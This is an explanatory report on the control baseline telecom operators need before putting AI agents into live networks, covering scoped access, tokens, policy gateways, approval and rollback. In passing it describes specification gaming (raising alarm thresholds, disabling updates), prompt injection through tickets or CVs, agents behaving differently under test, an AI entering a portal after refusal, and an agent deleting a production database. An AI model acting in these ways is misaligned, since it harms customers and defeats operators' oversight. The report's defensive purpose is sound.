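# Minimum Controls for AI Agents Before Live Use in Telecom and Other Critical Infrastructure

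## AI agents in critical infrastructure and what a control baseline is

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, without a person directing each step. A tool is any function or interface through which the agent reads from or acts on another system, such as a query to an alarm database or a command that changes a router's settings. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would quickly hurt the public at large, such as telephone and data networks, power grids and water supply. Telecom operators have started to let AI change settings in production, meaning the live systems that serve customers, where a bad change could take down the network. An operator therefore has to decide which controls an agent needs before it goes live. A control is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects, limits or repairs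 harm, and the control baseline is the set of controls the operator chooses.

### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a model, today usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a lot of text to predict what comes next. The model by itself only produces text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published in May 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, lists the other parts: tools; outside data sources, such as equipment manuals or a web search; memory, which carries notes from one step or task to the next; and planning workflows, which break a goal into steps. Ordinary software connects all these parts.

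In a network, an alarm typically triggers a run. The surrounding software sends the model the text of the alarm, the goal and a list of available tools. The model returns a request, for instance to read last week's changes to the affected equipment. The software executes the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model requests a repair or opens a ticket for an engineer. The model never controls a router directly, because conventional code with its own access keys turns its requests into commands. An operator can therefore put a check between the request and the command without understanding how the model works internally.

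A fixed automation script has no such loop. An engineer writes every branch in advance, such as tilting the antennas at sites B and C up by two degrees if site A fails, and a colleague can read them all before the script runs. An agent gets a goal and works out the branches itself. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026) defines an autonomous agent as an AI-driven software entity that can accept a declarative goal and execute "non-deterministic tasks". The document is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and is not itself a standard. Non-deterministic means that the same input can lead to different actions. ASD's ACSC attributes this to randomness in how the model picks its words, differences in the surrounding text, and changes in the environment. Testing an agent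 once on a given input therefore doesn't show what it will do with that input next time, as it would for a script.

The line between scripts and agents is not sharp. For example, a program might ask an LLM to sort an alarm into one of five classes, then follow the branch an engineer wrote for that class. This program contains a model but is still much closer to a script than an agent, because its list of possible actions is short and fixed.

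### What agents do in telecom networks now

Two American operators described how they use AI in their networks in a Reuters report of 23 October 2026. AT&T's software analyzes trouble tickets (records of reported faults) to find likely fixes, and in some cases carries out the repair. When a cell site goes down, T-Mobile uses AI to adjust the antennas of nearby sites so that they cover part of the gap. Jeremy Legg, AT&T's chief technology officer, said that handing entire networks to AI is still "years away" because complex problems need people.

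During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the automated system made more than 30,000 antenna adjustments, according to T-Mobile (2026). The company reports that 68% of the customers who had lost coverage had it back within an hour and 98% within eight hours, while Reuters, quoting T-Mobile's chief technology officer, gives 66% and 90%. Neither pair of figures measures the software's effect alone, because T-Mobile credits the recovery to both the adjustments and its generators. For planned events, *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* (Tomás, 2026) reports more than 11,000 automatic capacity adjustments in 12 cities during the World Cup.

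It is less clear than the press coverage suggests whether all this is the work of agents. T-Mobile's self-organizing network, the system behind the storm figures, predates the current wave of LLM agents. Its new AutoPilot function, which the company was extending nationwide in November 2026, is closer to an agent because it starts from a desired outcome and identifies the adjustments that would achieve it, but that description would fit an optimisation algorithm as well as a language model. *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026) finds that most operators are still piloting agentic AI. Verizon plans to put a controller for its radio network into service nationwide and to test and deploy programs on it that detect anomalies and explain their causes, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)*.

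Operators measure their progress on a scale from TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers. The table condenses the wording of TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024). In a closed loop, the system measures, decides, acts and measures again without waiting for a person.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | Helps with monitoring; people carry out every changing task |
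| 1 | Assisted operation | Runs a specific, repetitive subtask that staff configured beforehand |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Runs a closed loop for certain units, in certain conditions, by fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Senses changes in real time and adjusts itself in certain parts of the network, under policies that staff can reprogram |
| 4 | High autonomy | Decides across several parts of the network, using prediction and AI models that go on learning |
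| 5 | Full autonomy | Runs closed loops across many services and network domains, partners' included, over the whole life cycle |

A level 4 network still has an operations team. According to *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, from Telecoms Tech News, the system handles awareness, analysis, decision and execution at level 4, but people and machines share the setting of goals, and the system sets its own goals only at level 5. TM Forum also approaches level 4 by scenario, meaning one kind of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. An operator can therefore be at level 4 for one job and level 2 for most others. Most operators are between levels 2 and 3, according to a TM Forum report cited in Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* (2026). IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a vendor's survey,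 puts the share running highly autonomous networks at 6%.

The 4.5 in that headline is T-Mobile's own score for Dynamic CX, a function that prepares the radio network for crowds. Ankur Kapoor, the company's chief network officer, told Fierce Network that he would call it level 5 once it catches 99% of local events; it now catches a little over 95%. TM Forum's definition of level 5 has no such test, and it requires a breadth of services and domains that a single radio function does not have. More important for anyone approving an agent, the scale measures how much the system decides, not how well. "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," Guy Lupo of TM Forum told TelecomTV for *Autonomous networks are one thing*.

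### Where the agent works

A mistake by the same agent software can do very different amounts of harm depending on where the software is used. In office and customer systems, it handles records. *Bringing Agentic Power to Bear Across AT&T's Entire Business* (Markus, 2025) describes the first production tool from AT&T's in-house agent builder, which takes customers' service update requests, synchronises the data across systems and installs the new information, with human checkpoints along the way. A mistake there means a wrong order, which an operator can usually correct, or a leaked file, which is harder to repair. T-Mobile's data breaches, including those of 2021 and 2023, affected more than 100 million customer accounts in all, and none required an AI agent.

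Network management systems configure the equipment that carries traffic. A bad command from one can cut off thousands of people at once, including anyone trying to call an ambulance, though engineers can often restore service by reverting the setting.

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as the breakers in a substation or the pumps in a waterworks. A wrong setting can burn out a transformer or injure a worker, and restoring the old setting does not undo that harm. In December 2025, the US cyber security agency CISA and partner agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which warns that AI models of a physical process can drift away from the real process over time and that AI can bypass safety procedures.

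Telecom networks fall on both sides of this boundary. During the January storm, T-Mobile also used AI to power down cell sites based on the state of their batteries, as its chief technology officer told Fierce Network for *MWC 2026*. An agent with that permission manages a network and switches physical equipment in the same action, so its controls should depend on what its commands can reach, whichever department owns it.

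### An invented operator

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a mobile operator uses an AI agent to investigate alarms and change settings on 4,000 radio cells (areas each covered by one set of antennas) and the routers that serve them. The agent reads alarms, traffic measurements, the log of past changes, and free-text tickets written by technicians. It can change antenna tilt, transmission power and routes over the management network, which staff and software use to configure equipment. Customers' calls and data travel over separate connections.

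The agent makes about 200 changes a day, or one every seven minutes. This is a realistic order of magnitude, since T-Mobile's 11,000 World Cup adjustments average about 280 a day over the 39-day tournament. If all 200 changes were to cells, an average cell would be changed every 20 days. But some errors affect far more of the network than others. A wrong antenna tilt worsens reception in one neighbourhood, while a wrong route on a router can cut off every cell behind it.

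### Four ways an agent does harm

The simplest kind of failure is error. ASD's ACSC notes that LLMs tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions. Even with the right goal and no interference, the hypothetical operator's agent might mistake a site without mains power for one with a misaligned antenna. It might then re-aim the neighbouring antennas accordingly, and a street that still had coverage would lose it.

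An agent can also reach its goal in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots. An agent scored on how quickly it clears alarms on the 4,000 cells could raise the threshold at which an alarm sounds. This is worse than an error in one respect, because a dashboard that counts open alarms would show an improvement. TelecomTV mentions a related real incident in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal after its initial request was refused.

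In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads, causing the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. The Record, a security news site, describes a CV with a hidden instruction for the screening software to approve the candidate for interview. In the invented network, a technician's ticket or a device's name field could contain a similar instruction to change a route.

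The weakness comes from how LLMs process text. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form, and software engineers can prevent it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. An LLM takes in both as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), observes that current countermeasures (detecting attempts, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking the data as data) all impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. The NCSC therefore warns that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated", as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with its own authority that someone with less authority can trick into using that authority.

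A case in the ACSC guidance shows that the confused deputy problem can arise without hidden text. An insider outside the privileged IT group openly asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider has no right to delete them.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can bypass its model. Agents prove their identity to other systems with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal where an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them badly. A thief with the invented agent's token can send commands directly to the routers, and the logs will show the agent's name beside each one.

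All four may look the same from the control room, where operators see a block of cells go dark after a change by the agent, but they require different controls. A more capable model should make fewer errors, but neither a better model nor more careful instructions will stop a thief who uses a copied token without going through the model. Limiting what the agent's account may do caps the damage in all four cases.

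### What a control baseline is

An AI agent's control baseline is the set of controls that must be in place and shown to work before the agent may enter production. An operator that has written a procedure for undoing the agent's changes but has never run it does not meet the baseline, because it has not shown that the procedure works. The baseline requires proof because operators can trust their AI without having evidence that it is trustworthy. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM's research institute, reported by TelecomTV, 72% of operators believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it.

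The term "control baseline" comes from general computer security. In the sense relevant here, the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the set of controls that apply to a system in order to meet legal, regulatory or policy requirements and to manage risk. The glossary also lists other meanings, including the one many network engineers know, a snapshot of hardware and software at a given moment. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* offers three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, as starting points, and each organisation tailors the one that fits. An agent's baseline is the tailored set of controls, which must be in place before the agent goes live.

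NIST publishes overlays for particular technologies, which are sets of controls it derives by tailoring a baseline. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed use cases. (The name follows an executive order directing US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) So far the project has released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, so NIST does not yet have a finished agent overlay that operators can use.

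A baseline is different from a risk assessment and from a standard, though people often use the word for both. A risk assessment comes first and estimates what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. For example, one wrong route could take a hundred of the hypothetical operator's cells out of service for an hour. The baseline lists what the operator requires in light of that estimate. A standard is a published set of requirements or practices for many organisations. The operator may draw controls from several standards, and will have to fill in details that no standard can contain, such as how many cells the agent may change in an hour.

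A certificate is a certifying body's statement that an organisation or product met a named set of requirements when it was examined. In October 2026, TM Forum announced one for telecom AI, the Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, which requires operators to produce evidence that their controls exist and work. Some of that evidence may also serve for the baseline. But if the invented operator gives its agent a new tool the week after the audit, it still holds the certificate and needs to check the baseline again. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It has to show why the controls listed in the baseline are enough.

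## What published baselines require and what "minimum" means

Security agencies, standards bodies and an insurance start-up have published lists of AI controls that an operator can draw on when writing a baseline for an agent. Almost none are binding, because following them is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The lists also differ on what "minimum" means, so an agent can meet one and fail another.

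### The joint guidance on agents

The most detailed of these lists is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 guidance from six cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The agencies sort the risks into five classes.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a company that gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit log records these actions as the normal work of a trusted agent. Design and configuration risks come from how builders put the system together. For example, if the software checks permissions only at start-up, it will keep acting on an approval after someone has withdrawn it.

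Behaviour risks include specification gaming, prompt injection and deception. An agent may act differently when it detects signs of a test, which limits what a good test result proves. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. For example, a small flaw in the coordinating software can make agents pass an unclear task back and forth until the system runs out of resources. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a result and each keeps only part of the record, so nobody can tell which one caused an error.

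The classes overlap. The attack on the purchasing agent begins with a weak component, succeeds because the agent has too much access, and stays hidden because the log looks normal. An operator can use the five classes to help find problems, but shouldn't expect to address each one with a single control.

Appendix A of the guidance lists prerequisites for introducing an agent. Organisations should limit its access to the exact resources, operations and period it needs, and give it credentials that expire when the job is complete. They should build the infrastructure in a sandbox (an environment closed off from other systems) with encryption and rate limits, and check that messages between components are recent and unaltered. They should use only components they understand, model the likely threats, and rehearse their response to incidents. Under these rules, the invented operator's agent could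 change antenna tilt on the cells around a failed site for the length of one repair, but would have no standing permission to change all 4,000.

The appendix is an incomplete baseline, although its title suggests otherwise. It does not include human approval, a log of the agent's actions, a specific means of stopping the agent, or rollback. An operator could therefore meet every item in the appendix and still launch an agent that nobody can interrupt. Most of the missing controls appear in the main text as recommended practices.

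### Should agents do only low-risk work?

One sentence in the introduction advises organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Of all the paper's advice, this would affect a telecom operator most. Taken literally, it rules out the invented operator's agent, or at least its power to change routes.

The rest of the guidance is less strict. Its conclusion recommends "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier ones may follow, and the recommended practices include phased deployment with growing access and autonomy. For high-stakes actions, the agencies say that several agents should agree and a person should approve. These passages are compatible with the introduction if the high-stakes controls are meant to catch an agent that strays from its low-risk task, as another recommended practice is. They are also compatible if the introduction's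 limit is temporary, and the agencies do link their caution to the immaturity of current standards and tests.

The best argument for the limit is that operators may be unable to prove their controls work. The agencies say weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. The UK's NCSC, one of the six agencies, also doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. An operator that can't show its controls will hold can still limit the damage an agent could do. The agencies add that organisations have other options for repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. T-Mobile's storm recovery fits this point, because the system that made those 30,000 adjustments predates LLM agents.

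Keeping agents out also has drawbacks. In April 2026, a month before the joint guidance, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gave agents for autonomous cybersecurity incident response as an example of AI that critical infrastructure may use, provided that their guardrails have been tested and verified. Sheh and Stanley work at NIST, which did not sign the joint guidance. An incident response agent might disconnect part of a substation's network to contain an intruder, which is not a low-risk action. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report of November 2026 based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, urges the US government to make AI-enabled defences possible in operational technology. It argues that attackers using AI already move too fast for traditional defences. But "AI-enabled" also describes a tool that only raises an alarm, so the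 report doesn't settle how much an agent should do by itself.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A defender may therefore need software that acts in seconds, but that software may also do damage before an engineer notices.

A ban may also fail to keep agents out, and advice against using an agent for risky work is little help to an operator that will do so anyway. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid and protecting communications networks, while few guardrails have emerged. They want safeguards built in now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

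The limit therefore works better as a default, with operators required to justify any exception, and it should apply to actions rather than to whole agents. In the invented network, reading alarms is low-risk. Tilting one antenna probably is too, since it affects one neighbourhood and an engineer can reverse it. Changing a route on a router that serves a hundred cells is not low-risk, regardless of how the agent is classified.

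### The other documents and their legal force

The four broad principles for operational technology published in December 2025 are advice, like the agent guidance, but they cover AI of every kind, not only agents. All six agencies behind the agent guidance took part, along with the FBI and the German and Dutch cyber agencies. CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) says the first principle is to understand the risks AI brings to operational technology, and the second asks owners to consider whether AI suits the job. The New Zealand NCSC's *Joint Guidance* summarises the other two, which concern governance and safety and call for continuous testing, oversight mechanisms, transparency and a place for AI in incident response plans.

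ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, EN 304 223, and its wording is firmer. ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecoms, uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to claim conformity and "should" for recommendations. An earlier version had 13 principles and 72 trackable provisions across five phases, from design to end of life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. National standards organisations then voted to approve the European standard, IoT Insider reports.

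The standard is not law. A European standard gains legal weight mainly when EU legislation relies on it, and the catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. An operator has to meet the "shall" requirements only if it claims conformity or signs a contract that requires it.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written an addendum on agents to the federal government's AI technical standard. It is best-practice guidance for government agencies, though telecom companies can borrow from it. The addendum covers agents from governance to decommissioning and explicitly calls for a kill switch. It also suggests a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and step in when necessary. The joint guidance instead calls for approval before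 any high-impact action. At the invented operator, prior approval would let an engineer stop a bad route that someone watching the system might notice only after customers had lost service.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Organisations that follow it restrict an agent's tools, access and autonomy in advance and keep people accountable for what the agent does. AIUC-1 is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that works on insurance for AI agents. Auditors can certify an agent against it, and a buyer or insurer can make the certificate a condition of doing business.

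### What NIST has and has not finished

As of October 2026, NIST had not published even a draft of its control overlays for agents. According to Digital Health Insights, the overlays will assume that an organisation already has ordinary enterprise controls. An operator can therefore put those controls in place without waiting for the overlays.

The profile for critical infrastructure is no further along. Sheh and Stanley's note of 7 April 2026 announced it, and no draft appears to have followed by early December. The profile will apply NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which NIST is revising. The note lists topics, including old equipment, fail-safe operation and the need for deterministic behaviour, but contains no controls. Deterministic behaviour will be difficult for agents because an LLM can respond to the same alarm in different ways. The profile will have to specify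 whether deterministic checks around the model are enough.

Other NIST work covers neighbouring ground:

- In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. It offers a common vocabulary for later standards.
- NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for agents that break their operators' rules during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They address the developers of advanced models.
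- A concept paper asks how organisations should identify agents and control their access, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes.
- Guidance on incidents that involve autonomous agents is still only a plan, MeriTalk reports.

### The common core

The table compares the joint guidance, the Australian addendum and the principles for operational technology. No entry is mandatory for a private operator. "Not named" in the last two columns means that the item does not appear in the statements and principles themselves, though the detailed provisions under them may include it.

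| Control | ASD's ACSC, Appendix A | ASD's ACSC, main text | Digital Transformation Agency | CISA, four principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped access | Advised | Advised | Advised for tools | Not named |
| Isolation | Advised | Advised | Not named | Not named |
| Human approval | Absent | Advised for high-impact actions | Advised at set decision points | Advised as "oversight" |
| Logging | Absent | Advised | Advised, including reasoning | Advised as "transparency" |
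| Monitoring | Advised for components | Advised | Advised | Advised as "oversight" |
| Means of stopping | Absent | Advised as interruption during a task | Advised as a kill switch | Not named |
| Rollback | Absent | Advised | Advised | Not named |
| Testing the agent | Absent | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| Incident response | Advised | Advised | Advised as fallback and repair | Advised |

All three documents include human oversight, some record of what the agent does, monitoring, testing and an incident plan. The two documents written about agents add scoped access, rollback and a way to stop the agent. Isolation has the least support, although the joint guidance covers it in detail.

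The joint guidance and the Australian addendum both call for a return to an earlier state, but they differ on what to restore. The joint guidance recommends returning the system to earlier, known-good agent behaviour, which means restoring a previous version of the agent. This won't restore a route that the agent has already changed. The Australian addendum calls for a return to the last known safe state, which comes closer to what a network operator needs.

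### Three meanings of "minimum"

A flat minimum is one list that every agent must meet, and Appendix A has this form. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict harm. The manager who rates an agent's risk is often the one who wants to launch it, and a fixed list leaves that manager less room to argue. An auditor can also check agents against the list quickly and compare them. But one list cannot be strong enough for dangerous agents without burdening the rest. If an operator requires a rehearsed rollback for an agent that only summarises equipment manuals, it wastes its engineers' time, and its staff will learn to treat the list as paperwork.

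A graded minimum requires more controls for agents that could do more harm. NIST's general baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems work this way, and the Australian addendum calls for safeguards in proportion to use. The joint guidance grades individual actions. Several agents should agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a person should also approve a high-stakes one. Grading lets reviewers spend their limited time on the riskiest actions. If an engineer at the invented operator needed ten minutes to review a change, reviewing all 200 would take about 33 hours a day. If ten of them were route changes, reviewing only those would take an hour and 40 minutes. This approach depends on someone assigning the right grades and keeping them up to date.

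An outcome-based minimum states what the operator must achieve, but not how. The preliminary NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin Procter, describes the profile as a set of recommended considerations rather than requirements. The firm adds that the profile is voluntary for most organisations, but that regulators and customers tend to see organisations that follow such resources as more secure.

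Requiring an outcome but leaving the means open suits networks that mix old and new equipment. A router from 2010 may have no way to restrict an account to certain commands, but the operator can put a gateway in front of it that blocks all other commands. The main objection is that operators can easily claim outcomes that are hard to check. Two operators can both promise to "limit harmful changes" when one would stop its agent after five cells and the other after 500. An outcome like this needs a number and a test before it can serve as a minimum.

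### A read-only agent with subscriber data

Suppose the invented operator adds an agent that helps staff with customer complaints. It can read subscriber records, including phone numbers and locations, and search the web for known handset faults. It can't change records or network settings.

A graded minimum that measures harm in lost service would wrongly put this agent in the lowest class. The agent's database access is read-only, but it can still send data outside the company. For example, a complaint could contain a hidden instruction to include the customer's phone number in a web search, which would disclose the number. NIST's general baselines avoid this mistake by rating confidentiality, integrity and availability separately and using the highest of the three. The joint guidance also avoids it, since a task has to be both low-risk and non-sensitive, and this one is plainly sensitive.

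A flat list of controls suits this agent poorly. Rollback doesn't help because nobody can recall a leaked record. Scoped access helps a great deal if the agent can see only the complaining customer's record, and only while the complaint is open. The agent's memory also needs a limit, or the agent may carry details from one customer's case into the next. The Australian addendum has a separate statement on memory for this reason.

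An outcome such as "no subscriber record leaves the operator's systems without authorisation" describes the danger directly. The operator could achieve it by removing the agent's web search or by masking phone numbers before the agent sees them, then test the result by planting fake records and watching the outgoing traffic. If the operator had relied on the model to refuse, a test that found no leaks would be weak evidence, since the model may still comply later. The same result would be stronger evidence if the operator had removed the web search, because the protection would no longer depend on the model refusing.

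### A low-risk agent whose output another agent uses

Suppose the operator splits its agent in two. A diagnosis agent reads alarms and writes down the likely cause. It has no access to equipment, so the operator rates it low-risk. A repair agent reads the diagnosis and changes the antennas or routes.

If the diagnosis agent handles 200 cases a day and gets 1% of them wrong, the repair agent receives two false diagnoses a day. The checks on messages between components in Appendix A would not catch them, because they show only that a diagnosis is recent and unaltered. For actions of moderate stakes, the joint guidance recommends agreement among several agents, but how much this helps depends on what information the other agents use. An agent that compares each diagnosis with the site's power readings and catches 90% of the errors would reduce bad repairs to about one every five days. If it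 sees only the written diagnosis, it will probably let both errors through because it has nothing to compare the diagnosis with.

A graded minimum can cover this case if the operator grades an agent by everything its output can trigger without an independent check. The diagnosis agent then belongs in the same class as the repair agent. An outcome-based minimum also covers it, for example by requiring that no false diagnosis take more than five cells out of service. But if different teams own the two agents, each can say the other is responsible for the outcome, so the operator has to name one owner for the whole chain.

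The operator can combine the three kinds of minimum. It can require a few controls of every agent, such as an identity of its own, scoped access and a log, then add more according to the data an agent can see and the actions it can set off. Where old equipment rules out the usual measure, it can state the required outcome instead. The grades need the most upkeep. The diagnosis agent might run for a year with only engineers reading its output, and then another team connects the repair agent to it. The diagnosis agent's risk rises that day, although its code, permissions and behaviour are unchanged. A review of the agent alone would find nothing new, so the operator also needs a record of which systems use each agent's output, and a rule that nobody connects another system to that output without regrading the agent.

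## Access scoping: identity, permissions and credentials

Access scoping limits which systems an agent can reach, what it can do there and for how long. It applies least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Enforcing that rule has two requirements: the systems an agent calls have to be able to identify it, and a control outside the agent has to allow or block each call.

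### One request, from alarm to antenna

Suppose a cell site in the invented operator's network fails at 02:40. The agent calculates that tilting an antenna at a neighbouring site up by two degrees would cover part of the gap.

The agent has its own entry in a registry and its own cryptographic key, separate from any engineer's account. ASD's ACSC recommends denying access to any agent or key missing from the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) names SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, as one way to set this up. Letting the agent log in as the engineer who installed it is quicker, but the router's log then can't show which of them changed a route. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (August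 2026) describes such sharing as already common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability.

Next, the agent uses its key to get a token from an authorisation server. The token is signed data that other systems accept as proof of access. It names the agent, the outage ticket and the tilt tool, and expires after 15 minutes. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, but Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to the agent's key, so a thief needs both. Many prototypes instead use static API keys, which are riskier. NIST points out that these keys don't prove who is calling, give broad access, and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

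Short token lifetimes do not help if an attacker can forge new tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. The operator has to protect the authorisation server's signing key at least as strongly as it protects the routers.

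The model now returns a request to set the antenna's tilt to a given value. The surrounding software attaches the token and sends the request to a gateway in front of the management network. The token never needs to appear in the model's input, and if it's kept out, a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it.

The gateway passes the request to a policy decision point, a service outside the agent that allows or refuses each of the agent's requests. This service checks the agent's identity, the tool, the cell, the new value and the time against rules the operator has written. Unlike the model, it always gives the same decision for the same request in the same circumstances.

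If a request is allowed, the gateway translates it into the equipment's own command and sends it with a password that only the gateway holds. This works even for old equipment that can't read tokens. But the gateway has to be the only route to the equipment. If the agent's server can also connect directly to the antenna controller, requests sent that way bypass the rules.

### Why permission needs a check at each call

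Checking an agent only at start-up is simpler than rechecking it during use, but an attacker who compromises it later can exploit the access it was given. ASD's ACSC describes a customer support agent with a scheduling component from another company. The organisation grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on stored approvals, and the attacker reaches account management and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

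At the hypothetical operator, the agent makes a change about every seven minutes. An approval that lasts an eight-hour shift covers about 67 changes, and it remains valid even if the operator withdraws the agent's rights after the first one. A 15-minute token covers about two changes. If the system checks the agent's rights at each call, the agent's next request after the withdrawal fails.

Some limits also cannot be checked at start-up because they depend on conditions that change while the agent runs. Whether the agent has used up its hourly allowance depends on what it did in the past hour, and whether it may act on a cell can depend on which tickets are open at the time.

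The policy decision point adds another point of failure. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters to an agent that acts every seven minutes, but an outage does. If the gateway allows requests whenever it can't reach the policy decision point, an attacker can remove every limit by knocking that service offline. If the gateway refuses them, the agent stops, possibly during a storm when the operator needs it most. Refusing is the better choice for network changes, because engineers can still make urgent changes themselves and the operator can run a second copy of the service. The agent could continue reading alarms under a simpler rule during an outage.

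### A sample policy

The policy below, with invented figures, would suit the operator's agent. The policy decision point refuses anything it does not list.

| Limit | What the agent may do | Example of a refused request |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read alarms, measurements, tickets and the change log; set tilt and power; change a route with an engineer's approval | Change a route without approval |
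| Regions | Change only cells and routers that serve or border a site with an open outage ticket | Tilt an antenna in another city |
| Parameters | Antenna tilt, transmission power, routes | Raise the threshold of an alarm |
| Value ranges | Tilt within 2 degrees of the planned setting; power within 3 decibels of it | Tilt an antenna by 6 degrees |
| Hours | Tilt and power at any hour; routes from 01:00 to 05:00 | Change a route at noon |
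| Number of changes | 5 cells per ticket; 20 changes an hour in total | Change a sixth cell under one ticket |

The request at 02:40 passes because it concerns the tilt of a neighbouring cell, stays within two degrees of the plan, and is the first change under its ticket.

The policy measures the two-degree limit from the antenna's planned setting. If it measured from the current setting, five permitted changes in a row could move the antenna by ten degrees. The policy also leaves alarm thresholds off the list of permitted changes, so the agent can't clear alarms by making them harder to trigger.

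The hourly limit is harder to set. A limit chosen for a quiet week would be far too low in a storm like the one T-Mobile faced in January. The operator could write a second policy with higher limits and let a named duty manager switch to it for a few hours. The agent must not be able to switch policies itself.

Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment, but they do not answer the question. Records of past repairs are a practical starting point. If engineers handled last year's outages without ever changing an antenna's tilt by more than two degrees, the agent probably doesn't need to either. When a request is refused, either the policy is too tight or the agent is straying from its task, and someone has to work out which before loosening the policy.

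The alternative is blanket permission, which avoids that work but leaves the agent free to do damage when something unexpected happens. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting a whole production database and the backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. This is one company's account of its own failure, but it illustrates the risk of giving an agent far more permission than its task requires.

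### Why roles are too coarse

Most companies assign permissions by role. At an operator with 4,000 cells, for example, every radio engineer might be able to change any setting on any cell. The operator can tolerate this because an engineer works on a few cells at a time, knows the area and would hesitate before changing a hundred. An agent with the same role could send commands to all 4,000 before anyone noticed.

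The operator could define narrower roles, but the number grows quickly. Covering every combination of 20 regions, three parameters and two time windows would take 120 roles, and none of them would limit access to the time a particular ticket is open.

Attribute-based access control grants or denies each request based on facts about the caller, the target, the action and the circumstances. For example, a single rule can allow the agent to adjust the antenna tilt of any cell that borders a site with an open outage ticket. When an engineer closes the ticket, the permission lapses without anyone editing a role. Booth and colleagues consider one such standard, Next Generation Access Control, suitable for agents because it supports delegation, least privilege and policy changes triggered by events. Roles are still useful for setting broad limits first, such as keeping a network agent out of the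 payroll system.

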